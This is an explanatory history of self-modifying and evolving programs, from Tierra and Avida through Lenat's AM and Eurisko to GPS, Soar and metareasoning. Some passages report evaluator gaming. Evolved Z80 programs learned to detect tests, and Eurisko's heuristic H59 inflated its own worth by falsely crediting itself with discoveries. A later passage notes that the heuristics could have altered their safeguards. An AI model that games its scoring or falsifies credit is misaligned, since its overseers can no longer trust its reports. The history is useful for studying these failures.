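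Programs of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance to this parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that got around the resistance. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheaters of 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation.

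Ray had planned none of this behavior, and its range is impressive for a program that began with 80 instructions. But the programs got better only at reproducing in Tierra. The parasite did well by losing a routine. The smallest program to emerge had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, the University of Delaware's Messenger reported.

### Avida

Experimenters can make programs evolve abilities beyond replication by rewarding those abilities with processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in a system called Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). Each population began as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only replicate. A program that computed one of nine logic functions then ran faster, by a factor of 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for the hardest. The hardest was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings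 and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs a 0 only if both bits are 1, and computing EQU takes at least five NANDs.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tried about 75% more different programs, on average, than those rewarded for everything. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was necessary, but some of them had to be rewarded. This supports Newell's idea of rewarding subgoals, though the experiment shares its limitation, because the experimenters had to choose the functions and set the rewards.

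Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111, just after a mutation that had destroyed the program's ability to compute a simpler function and cut its fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that earlier mutation in the step 111 program, it could no longer compute EQU. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation at the step just before EQU. An acceptance rule that keeps only immediate improvements, like the sorting program's, would have rejected all three mutations. Evolution can get past such a step because a less fit program may still have a few offspring before its line dies out.

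### Replicators from random bytes

Both Tierra and Avida started with a replicator that a person had written. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs run in BFF, a very simple language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and cuts it in half again. It doesn't score the programs or give them a task. Some instructions copy bytes from one place to another, so either program can overwrite itself or its partner.

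Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 rounds. They did so about as often when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, so the replicators were rarely there from the start. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. The result depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the researchers never saw a replicator arise, although ones they wrote by hand spread quickly.

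A follow-up by some of the same researchers undermines the explanation. The 2024 experiments had detected replicators by their takeover of the population. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognizes a replicator as soon as it appears, and counted how many programs each method went through before finding one:

| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Letting BFF programs interact | 5 million |
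| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The byte 64 makes it easier to line up a copy with its destination, because each program is 64 bytes long. Interaction was faster than the most naive guessing, but slightly better-informed guessing was more than ten times faster than interaction. Random mutation of existing programs, using either of the last two mixtures, was also faster than interaction at mutation rates similar to the rate at which BFF programs change one another. The comparison wasn't quite even, because a person who knew the language chose those mixtures, but flipping a coin between instructions and filler takes very little knowledge. A replicator still needs interaction to spread through the other programs and take over.

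### Replicating and solving problems

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether random programs could evolve to replicate and to do something useful at the same time. They used 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and divided them into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to compute. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs had up to a 100% chance of interacting with another program, compared with 30% for one that failed. Programs that passed still had to copy themselves.

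Programs evolved both to copy themselves and to solve arithmetic tasks, but the two abilities competed for space. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes and left the rest for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose. This is the closest these experiments come to recursive self-improvement, because a change in how programs reproduced made further improvements possible. However, the compact replicators also withstood mutation better, and they took over even when there were no tasks to solve, though more slowly.

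The researchers also tried a version with built-in copying, which left all 32 bytes free for the task. Programs in this version solved more of the hard tasks. Requiring programs to copy themselves seems to be a handicap for solving problems, at least when they are this small.

Tierra, Avida and BFF differ in how much of evolution the programs carry out themselves. In Tierra, programs do the copying, while the operating system mutates and kills them. Ray found that once parasites existed, their inexact copying shuffled code between programs, and evolution could continue without outside mutations. Avida adds a list of rewards for performing tasks. In BFF without mutation, the programs make every change, and nothing outside them measures how good they are. Only Avida and the Z80 experiment produced programs that could do tasks a person had chosen, and both needed an outside evaluator. The source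 of variation matters less for producing such programs, and some recent systems use a language model to propose changes instead of random mutation.

An outside evaluator creates its own problem because programs can evolve to treat its test as a special case. In the Z80 experiment, the more steps a program took, the less chance it had to interact after passing the test. One of the processor's registers always held zero during an interaction, but during the test it held the test input, which was usually not zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this register and stop early if it wasn't zero. This did no harm because they still had to give the right answers, but nobody had intended them to distinguish tests from interactions.

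Solving easier tasks also helped programs solve harder ones in experiments by Cicala and colleagues. Populations worked on 32 tasks in separate groups but chose 5% of partners from the whole population, so programs that had solved easier tasks could spread to groups with harder ones. These populations did far better than a population 32 times the size of one group that worked on a single task. That population could solve only some of the simplest polynomials, and giving partial credit for near misses didn't help.

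### Growth without a ceiling

Evolution can keep improving programs indefinitely only if it keeps producing new kinds of programs. *Open-ended evolution* means the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity, though *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers don't fully agree on the definition. Unlike life on Earth, Tierra mostly didn't look open-ended. In its longest runs, where program size brought no automatic advantage, populations of programs about 80 instructions long suddenly gave way to populations of programs 400 to 800 instructions long, and lengths then stayed in that range. One run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, but only because Ray had set the system to favor large programs.

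It is easier to make evolving patterns grow than to make their growth useful. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models that score each pattern with a hash function, which turns any input into an essentially arbitrary number. When two patterns compete, the one with the higher score copies itself over the other. There are many more possible large patterns than small ones, so there is nearly always a higher score to find. Growth in the original model leveled off. A second version grew without limit but had little diversity, and a third showed no meaningful adaptation. A fourth combined growth, adaptation and diversity, but its patterns do nothing except compete, and its "complexity" means size. When Horiguchi and Sayama ran it in a much larger space, giant patterns sometimes took over, partly because the model chooses competitors by picking occupied cells at random,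 so a pattern of 100 cells gets picked 100 times as often as a single cell, whatever its score.

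## AM and Eurisko, programs that revise their own heuristics

Evolving programs change through mutation and chance overwriting, with no guidance about which changes are worth trying. Heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success, can provide some of that guidance. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that used heuristics to invent mathematical concepts. When the quality of AM's concepts fell, he built a successor, Eurisko, that could apply its heuristics to one another.

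### How AM worked

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality and union, but no concept of number. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes each concept as a record with about 25 "facets", including a definition, examples, generalizations and a number for its worth. Most facets were blank at first. The program only filled in facets, which sometimes produced a new concept with blank facets of its own.

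AM chose what to do next from an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of set equality. Each task was listed with the reasons for doing it and a priority calculated from those reasons. AM took the task with the highest priority, ran the relevant heuristics and returned to the agenda. If a heuristic proposed a task already on the list for a new reason, the task's priority went up. AM had no target theorem or concept, so it worked on whatever its rules rated as most interesting.

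Lenat later said that AM had 243 heuristics. One was to look at the inverse of any interesting function, and applying it to multiplication led to the divisors of a number. Another was to single out the inputs that give a function an extreme value. Applied to divisors, it picked out the numbers with the fewest, which are the primes. AM couldn't prove anything, but it conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

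Each definition was a short program in the language Lisp that tested whether something was an example of the concept. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), illustrated how AM changed these tests with the concept "set of sets". In English, its test was:

*s is a set, and every element of s is a set.*

Given the task of generalizing this concept, AM could replace "set" with "list":

*s is a list, and every element of s is a list.*

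AM then treated the new test as defining a similar but more general concept, and created a record for it. Later it might search for examples of the concept and conjectures about it. The edit only replaced one word with another, and nothing in AM guaranteed that the result would make sense. Here it did, because a list of lists is a valid mathematical object. A table of numbers, for example, is a list of lists.

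### Why AM ran down

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which is based partly on an interview with Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

Lenat's first explanation was that AM was still using heuristics written for sets after it had moved on to numbers. In his thesis he wrote that heuristics are often compiled hindsight, and a program can't have hindsight about a subject it has only just reached. He tested his explanation by adding some new heuristics by hand, but the hit rate rose only slightly.

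His later explanation was that the definitions had become too long. AM built new definitions out of old ones, so they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the edits that had worked on short definitions mostly produced nonsense. Suppose an edit changes one condition in a definition, and the new condition has a 95% chance of fitting with each of the others. The edit works 95% of the time in a definition with two conditions, but only about 23% of the time in one with 30, because the new condition has to fit with 29 others. Friedberg's machine had the same trouble with its 64 interdependent instructions. The small gain from the added heuristics suggests that the length of the definitions was the more serious problem.

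### Heuristics made of small parts

When Lenat began planning Eurisko in 1976, he assumed that AM's methods would work on heuristics as well as they had on sets, but "time after time, the results were terrible." Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, both large pieces of Lisp. Many of these parts ran to more than a page, so they were even harder to edit successfully than AM's longest definitions.

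Over the next six years, Lenat broke the heuristics up. Many of them printed something at the end, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. He did the same for other kinds of tests and actions, until the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Simple edits then began to produce useful heuristics again. Each slot's name also indicated what its code should look like. Code in the ThenDefineNewConcepts slot, for instance, consisted of commands that created new records, and it took about ten seconds per record.

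Eurisko stored heuristics as well as concepts in records called units. Lenat wrote it in RLL, a "representation language language" that he had developed with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. In RLL, every kind of slot has its own unit, which specifies which units can have that slot and what it can contain. Heuristics could edit these units too, so Eurisko could extend the vocabulary it used to describe everything else. When the Parts slots of its chip designs had accumulated dozens or even hundreds of entries, one heuristic proposed splitting the slot, and another split it by type into slots such as Gates and DopedRegions.

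Applying rules to themselves can be dangerous. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980) gives the example of a rule that destroys any unit requiring too many running statistics. The rule is also a unit, so it might eventually destroy itself.

Eurisko evaluated its units mainly by a worth between 0 and 1000, stored in each unit. A unit's worth depended on things like how much computing time it had wasted and how many of the changes made to it had been fruitful. This acceptance rule was much looser than the one in Samuel's checkers program, where Beta adopted a formula only after it had won a game. A new heuristic could stay in use for a long time before its worth showed whether it was any good.

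Lenat didn't at first separate heuristics that work on other heuristics from the rest. Eurisko later defined them as a class, mainly for what Lenat called aesthetic reasons, and kept the class because its members took much longer to run on heuristics than on ordinary concepts. They took longer because testing a concept may require only a few examples of it, while testing a heuristic may require using it to create a dozen concepts and then testing each one.

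### A failed edit and the rules it left behind

One cycle began with a heuristic called H12, which had succeeded many times. Another heuristic was to try generalizing any operator that had often succeeded. Heuristics counted as operators, so this rule added the task of generalizing H12 to an agenda.

H12 had a quick test, IfPotentiallyRelevant, which determined whether to run a slower and more careful test. The quick test joined its conditions with AND. One of Eurisko's heuristics made a copy of H12, called H12′, that joined them with OR instead. If a test had three independent conditions, each true half the time, it would pass one case in eight with AND and seven in eight with OR.

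H12′ did pass the quick test much more often. But it passed the careful test no more often than H12 had, so the extra cases were a waste of time, and the quick test itself was no faster. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
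- Never change the main connective in a slot.

Most rules drawn from a single failure are too general, so Eurisko applied each of these only some of the time and recorded how well the rule worked. The rule against replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the rule about IfPotentiallyRelevant.

This is type II learning, which Good had defined in 1959 without giving a design for it. The failure changed how Eurisko edited heuristics afterward. This also comes close to what Pu and colleagues require for recursion, because the heuristics that edit heuristics could themselves be edited in the same way. The improvement was modest, though. The new rules prevented one kind of bad edit but didn't suggest good ones, and Lenat gave no figures for how much time they saved.

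### The Traveller tournament

Eurisko's most famous success was in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Over a hundred pages of rules govern about 50 choices per ship, including armor, engines, fuel and weapons, and a fleet can have up to 100 different ships. Most battles require little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins.

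Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed fleets and simulated battles between them, about 10,000 in all according to Johnson. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favored the winner. It then checked these rules against past battles. If more than one survived, it designed fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. This is a sensible way to assign credit because it tests rival explanations separately.

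Eurisko still made mistakes. It lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships with enough armor were immune to them. From this it derived a rule that weapons with no effect at one of the game's ranges are probably not worth buying in large numbers. Energy guns can't hit anything at long range, but their main problem was armor. Lenat thought the rule was good anyway.

The final fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. One tiny ship was so agile that normal ships couldn't hit it, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round. Most opponents in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun, and a typical battle went like this:

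| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

In the first exchange Eurisko lost three times as many ships as its opponent, but these were only 16% of its fleet, while the opponent lost 25% of its own. One more exchange finished the battle. Lenat had never played the game before, but Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, and several opponents resigned early or without firing a shot.

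By the time Lenat wrote his 1983 paper, Eurisko had used about 1,300 hours of computer time on Traveller. He inspected the results after every 12 hours or so, about a hundred times in all, removing heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He therefore divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his own favor, and said that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. The program had produced all the unusual designs, but Lenat's judgment was part of its acceptance rule, and nobody knows how far it would have got without him.

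Many of the discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of 10, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was very good play, but Lenat acknowledged that it had little to do with real naval design.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmored ships. This is some of the best evidence that Eurisko's learning made its later learning faster. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would not have been enough time in the first year. General heuristics from 1981 had carried over, such as one that favored choices near, but not at, an extreme. But Lenat also had a year's experience by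 then, and the units describing the game were already in place. He did not enter in 1983, because the organizers had said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won again.

### Mathematics, Lisp and chips

Lenat also had Eurisko work on AM's original subject. He and two colleagues had condensed AM's 243 heuristics into about 50 that did most of the same work. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Lenat counted 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot among them. He estimated that Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time trying to produce heuristics and slot types. If that held throughout the run, each of the 18 successes took about seven hours on average.

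One of the new heuristics was that if a program is going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko derived this from the fact that multiplying is quick and factoring is slow. But it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had explored these subjects too thoroughly, or that the way he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge was too rigid.

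In a simulation of evolving animals, random mutation produced almost no improvement. Eurisko looked for changes that tended to occur together in improved animals and made those changes more likely to occur together in future. One animal then acquired thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation, and the population improved quickly.

Eurisko had more trouble with its own code. Two of its units represented the Lisp functions EQUAL, which tests whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, which is faster but tests whether they are the same object in memory. After conjecturing that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, Eurisko tried substituting one for the other in parts of its own program. Replacing EQUAL with EQ usually introduced a bug, because two separate lists can have identical contents. The substitutions occasionally improved the program, but Lenat concluded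 that large programs are so carefully balanced that random changes nearly always break them. Eurisko succeeded at programming only when it modified functions that Lenat had already divided into slots.

Eurisko did better at chip design. Lenat and the Stanford engineer James Gibbons used it to explore three-dimensional circuit design, a field with few established rules. It soon reinvented well-known components, including a standard type of transistor, and then produced a new device with two metal inputs that performed two logic functions at once. One path through it conducted if either input was high (OR), and a path at right angles conducted if either input was low (NAND). About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as long as the one for Traveller fleets. Some other results were less practical, such as a memory cell that, according to Johnson,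 would have worked best on the surface of a Möbius strip.

### The heuristic that took credit for others' work

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited until he worked out that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing itself.

Edits to Eurisko's heuristics had unintentionally produced one that raised its own score, and the scoring system then favored it, much as the Z80 experiment favored programs that could recognize a test. Recent AI agents have also gamed their evaluators. Lenat found such gaming particularly hard to prevent in Eurisko because heuristics had full access to its code and could have altered any safeguard he put there. He eventually added a small protected core.

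H59 also shows that such a core has to protect more than the evaluator, because H59 falsified the records that the scoring rule used without changing the rule itself.

Another heuristic was to eliminate all machine-created heuristics. It was machine-created itself, and luckily it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

Lenat also stored Eurisko's control code in units, so that the program could improve how it selected topics, tasks and heuristics. These units were useful for detecting infinite loops and for explaining to users what the program was doing. But Lenat admitted that every attempt by Eurisko to modify the control code had resulted in bugs, which he attributed to its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Yudkowsky later treated Eurisko as a forerunner of his own designs for self-improving AI.

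### The dispute over why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) made the standard criticism of this work. They argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was not always clear, which gave later researchers little to build on. Their example was AM, which performed impressively but used techniques they found "somewhat obscure".

Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, the language in which Lenat had written the definitions. Lisp has its roots in the mathematics of functions, so many useful mathematical ideas are very short programs in Lisp, and a small change to one often gives another. Lenat had already written that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke" when seen this way. Lisp was nowhere near as closely related to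 heuristics, which would explain why he took years to get useful new ones.

This account convincingly explains AM's early success and later decline, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because readers still could not check exactly what AM had done. The best evidence on that point came from Kenneth Haase, a doctoral student at MIT who rebuilt the program as Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986), he reported that his prototype had duplicated about half of AM's published performance, so AM's methods worked at least partly as described.

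But Haase found a large gap in the most important step, the one from sets to numbers. AM had generalized from equal lists to lists of the same size. A procedure called CANONIZE then looked for a way to transform lists so that any two of the same size became equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). Three Ts can stand for the number 3, and combining them with two Ts gives 5.

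Lenat had described CANONIZE as a general method for finding standard representations. Haase (1987) reported in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, that it recognized only a handful of simple changes to lists and that AM used it successfully just once, to produce the concept Lenat named "Numbers". All of AM's more significant discoveries depended on that one step, so the gap between Lenat's description and the program strongly supports Ritchie and Hanna's case.

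Haase considered Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting definitions, and divisors were five edits away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and then picked out primes as interesting. Such choices matter because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. With 115 concepts and a single way of combining two of them, there are 115², or 13,225, combinations. Combining those in pairs gives about 175 million more.

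He also proposed that a program can keep making discoveries only if its methods produce concepts that the same methods can work on, a condition he called closure. AM's rule for restricting an operation to an interesting set of inputs meets this condition. Restricting addition to primes led AM to Goldbach's conjecture, and it also produced a new operation that AM could have restricted again. CANONIZE fails the condition because it worked on lists with different kinds of elements but produced lists of identical Ts.

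Haase designed Cyrano to avoid this by storing classes, such as the class of all lists with five elements, as concepts that it could group again. He hoped that it would group numbers in the same way, but by 1987 it had not done so. Minsky supervised Haase's thesis on the subject, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (1990).

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a success but also a "methodological failure", because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. This is a little harsh, since Lenat had tried altering AM's priorities and adding concepts from geometry, and Haase praised him for returning to AM's failures when most AI researchers would have moved on. But in going from AM to Eurisko, Lenat changed the heuristics, the slots and the control system together, so we can't tell from Eurisko's results how much each change contributed.

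### The recovered source code

For about forty years, hardly anyone outside Lenat's circle could inspect either program. Lenat, who died in 2023, had said that he no longer had copies. That November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for some file names from Lenat's thesis, which listed the four files needed to copy AM, and found an archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that Lenat's files there had been password-protected until his death.

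The archive contains AM, Eurisko and some files for Traveller. Sengul (2024) describes how another programmer, seveno4, got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a version of Lenat's original programming environment that volunteers have revived for modern computers. The *EURISKO* repository that seveno4 published has the code and instructions for running it, but no experimental results.

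The recovery has confirmed that Eurisko was a working program and made the kind of checking that Ritchie and Hanna wanted much easier. No one has yet used the recovered files to reproduce the Traveller fleet or the 11 mathematical heuristics. The files come from Lenat's Stanford account, but he ran the Traveller battles on Xerox machines, so they may not match the version that won. If the Traveller files are complete, the most useful experiment would be to run Eurisko for another 1,300 hours without anyone removing its bad heuristics each morning.

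## Programs that reason about their own reasoning

Eurisko introduced a bug every time it edited its own control code, partly because it had so little information about how that code worked. Other researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and formulas, tried to give programs a usable description of their own reasoning. The earliest detailed plan came from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957.

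### GPS and its table of differences

GPS works on problems that consist of objects and operators, which turn one object into another. It compares the current object with the goal object, picks the most important difference, and looks in a table for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't yet be applied to the current object, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the object so that it can, and works on that subgoal in the same way.

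In their 1959 paper in Computers and Automation, Newell, Shaw and Simon used a small logic problem as an example. GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The first difference is in position, since R is on the wrong side. For differences in position, the table lists a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", which gives "(not-P implies Q) and R". The next difference is between "implies" and "or". GPS rejects one rule because applying it would first require removing an equally hard difference. A second rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", and another swap produces the target expression. The solution takes 16 goals and subgoals.

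The table is a simple model of what GPS's own operators do. For logic, it covered 12 operators and six kinds of difference, and the researchers filled it in themselves. They thought it would be "not difficult" to write a program that let GPS work out the entries. For example, comparing the two sides of the swapping rule shows that the letters change places, so the rule belongs under "position".

In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, Newell and Simon (1959) explored the more ambitious idea of letting GPS find the differences too, by treating the search for a good set as another problem. The objects would be sets of differences, and the operators would be ways to alter a set. A good set has to narrow the choice of operators, because looking in the table would be a waste of time if every difference pointed to all 12 operators. Their idea was perhaps the first specific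 proposal for a problem solver to improve its own methods by working on them as it would on any other problem.

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a version of GPS that did not work on its own differences. It could work on two subjects, logic and a river-crossing puzzle called missionaries and cannibals. For each, a programmer supplied the operators, the table and the routines that detected differences. To apply GPS to its own differences, someone would have had to add "sets of differences" as a third subject. Laird and Rosenbloom point out in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a history of Newell's research, that programmers also had to formulate each problem.

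Newell, Shaw and Simon expected that GPS would eventually use most of its heuristics to discover more specialized ones, such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines" in trigonometry. In their example, GPS roughly followed that heuristic without having it, but needed 33 goals to prove a single identity.

### Rules that choose among rules

When a program has many rules, dozens of them may apply at once. Randall Davis called this saturation. To deal with it, he gave his program TEIRESIAS meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try first. TEIRESIAS helped people build expert systems, which are programs that give advice in a specialized field. Davis developed it alongside MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections.

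Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, moved his examples from medicine to the stock market so that more readers could follow them. One ordinary rule recommends shares in an electric company, with a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, if the investment is long-term and low-risk and a recession is coming. Finding out whether a recession is coming may take a lot of computation, so one meta-rule covers the case where the leading economic indicators have been rising for months. It concludes, also with a strength of 0.7, that rules mentioning a recession are unlikely to be useful, and the system moves them toward the end of the list.

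The meta-rule only delays the use of the recession rule. Adding "the indicators have not been rising" as a condition of the recession rule itself would prevent the system from ever using that rule while the indicators were rising, even if a recession was on the way. The meta-rule also picks out rules by their content, so it automatically covers any recession rule that someone adds later.

The same inference engine, the part of the program that applies rules, ran both the ordinary rules and the meta-rules, which made the meta level easy to build. But MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule, so Davis wrote only about a dozen meta-rules, and he admitted that the mechanism was somewhat like "a solution looking for a problem". TEIRESIAS is therefore good evidence that a program can use explicit knowledge about its own rules, but not that doing so makes it faster. Because people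 wrote the meta-rules, the program was not improving its own strategy.

### Proving things about proofs

Richard Weyhrauch's *Prolegomena to a Theory of Mechanized Formal Reasoning* (1980) described FOL, a proof checker that could reason about its own proofs. FOL kept ordinary theories, such as one about numbers, alongside a theory called META, which was about the formulas and proofs of the other theories.

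Suppose a user has proved ten statements joined by "and" and wants them in reverse order. An ordinary proof takes the formula apart and joins the pieces again one by one. In META, the user can instead prove once that reordering any theorem of this form gives another theorem. A reflection principle lets FOL add a formula to the ordinary theory if META proves that it is a theorem of that theory, so each reordering then takes a single step.

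Weyhrauch also linked the vocabulary of META to FOL's own code and data. To check whether a formula was an "and" statement, FOL could run a routine on the stored formula instead of deriving the answer from axioms. This kept META's description of FOL consistent with the program itself.

A theorem in META works like a new rule of inference that must be proved before FOL can use it. Proof is a much stricter test than Eurisko's worth numbers, though Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. However, the user had to think of useful shortcuts and guide FOL's proofs.

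### The reflective tower

Brian Cantwell Smith's language 3-Lisp, which he presented in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), gave programs access to the process running them. An interpreter is a program that runs another program by reading its expressions and carrying them out. It keeps track of the current expression, the values of the variables, and what to do next. In 3-Lisp, a program can call a "reflective procedure", which receives all three as ordinary data and runs at the interpreter's level. The procedure can, for instance, change a variable's value or abandon a hopeless search and continue somewhere else.

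The interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program, so it has its own interpreter, which has another, and so on without end. Smith called this the reflective tower. An ordinary computer can run it because, at any moment, all but a few of the levels behave in the same standard way. The computer creates a level only when a program uses it, and runs fixed machine code in place of all the levels above.

3-Lisp lets a program change more about how it runs than most designs do. But it is a programming language, and it doesn't propose changes or test whether they help. Someone who wanted a self-improving program would still have to write the code for both.

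### One impasse in Soar

Soar combined reasoning about control with learning. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) described it as an architecture for general intelligence, meaning a fixed structure that could support the full range of cognitive tasks. Its knowledge consists of if-then rules. At each step, every rule that matches the current situation fires. Some rules add candidate operators and others add preferences among them. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to choose an operator. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it.

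The eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, provides a simple example:

| Start | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 6 4 | 8 □ 4 |
| 7 □ 5 | 7 6 5 |

Suppose the 7, 6 and 5 tiles can each move into the blank, and Soar has rules for proposing all three moves but no rule for choosing among them. This is a tie impasse, and the subgoal is to choose a move. Soar tries each move on a copy of the board. Moving the 6 puts it in its correct place, while moving the 7 or the 5 takes it out of its correct place. Soar records a preference for moving the 6, which breaks the tie and ends the subgoal.

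Soar then learns from the impasse through a process called chunking. It traces the result back to the facts it depended on that were already there before the impasse: where the blank was, that the 6 was next to it, and where the 6 belonged. It ignores facts that played no part, such as the position of the 1. It then replaces the particular tile and squares with variables and stores a new rule, called a chunk:

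*If a tile next to the blank belongs where the blank is, prefer to move that tile.*

The shortest solution to this puzzle is to move the 6, 8, 2, 1 and 8, in that order. The second move needs more searching, because no tile belongs in the center, but the new rule picks the third, fourth and fifth moves correctly without another impasse. The rule isn't perfect, since some positions require a different move first. Soar would have learned it anyway, because chunking stores the conclusion that Soar reached, including any mistake in the reasoning behind it.

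Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues tested chunking on part of a real job in *R1-Soar* (1985). R1 was a commercial program that configured computers for customers of Digital Equipment Corporation. With little built-in guidance, the Soar version needed 1,731 decisions to complete one test task. With chunking, it needed 485, and when it repeated the task with the 59 rules it had learned, it needed only 7. The drop to 485 is more impressive than the drop to 7, because it shows that rules learned early in the task helped with later parts. The drop to 7 mostly shows that Soar could remember a problem it had already solved.

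Chunking can also speed up later learning. Soar uses ordinary rules to work on its subgoals, so a chunk from one impasse can help resolve the next. This counts as recursive self-improvement under the looser definition in the survey of test-time intelligence, because a change that Soar keeps affects how it makes the next one. It fails the stricter test of Pu and colleagues because the chunking procedure never changes.

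### Who controls the controller?

If a program needs a controller to decide what to think about, it may need a second controller to decide how long the first should spend on that decision. If every controller needed another, the program would never start its task.

TEIRESIAS, 3-Lisp and Soar all rely on something fixed to avoid an infinite regress, in which each level of reasoning needs another level to control it. If no meta-rule in TEIRESIAS applies, the inference engine goes through the ordinary rules anyway. 3-Lisp uses the standard interpreter for every level that a program hasn't altered. Soar reasons about a choice only when its rules fail to settle it, and its decision procedure doesn't need rules of its own. A fixed controller can still waste time, for example by examining a choice in detail when either option would do.

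Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, gave a general rule for when to stop thinking. Their rule treats a computation as an action with a cost, and its benefit comes from the chance that it will lead to a better choice:

net value = expected value of the choice after computing − value of the current best choice − cost of the time

The program should run the computation only if the net value is positive.

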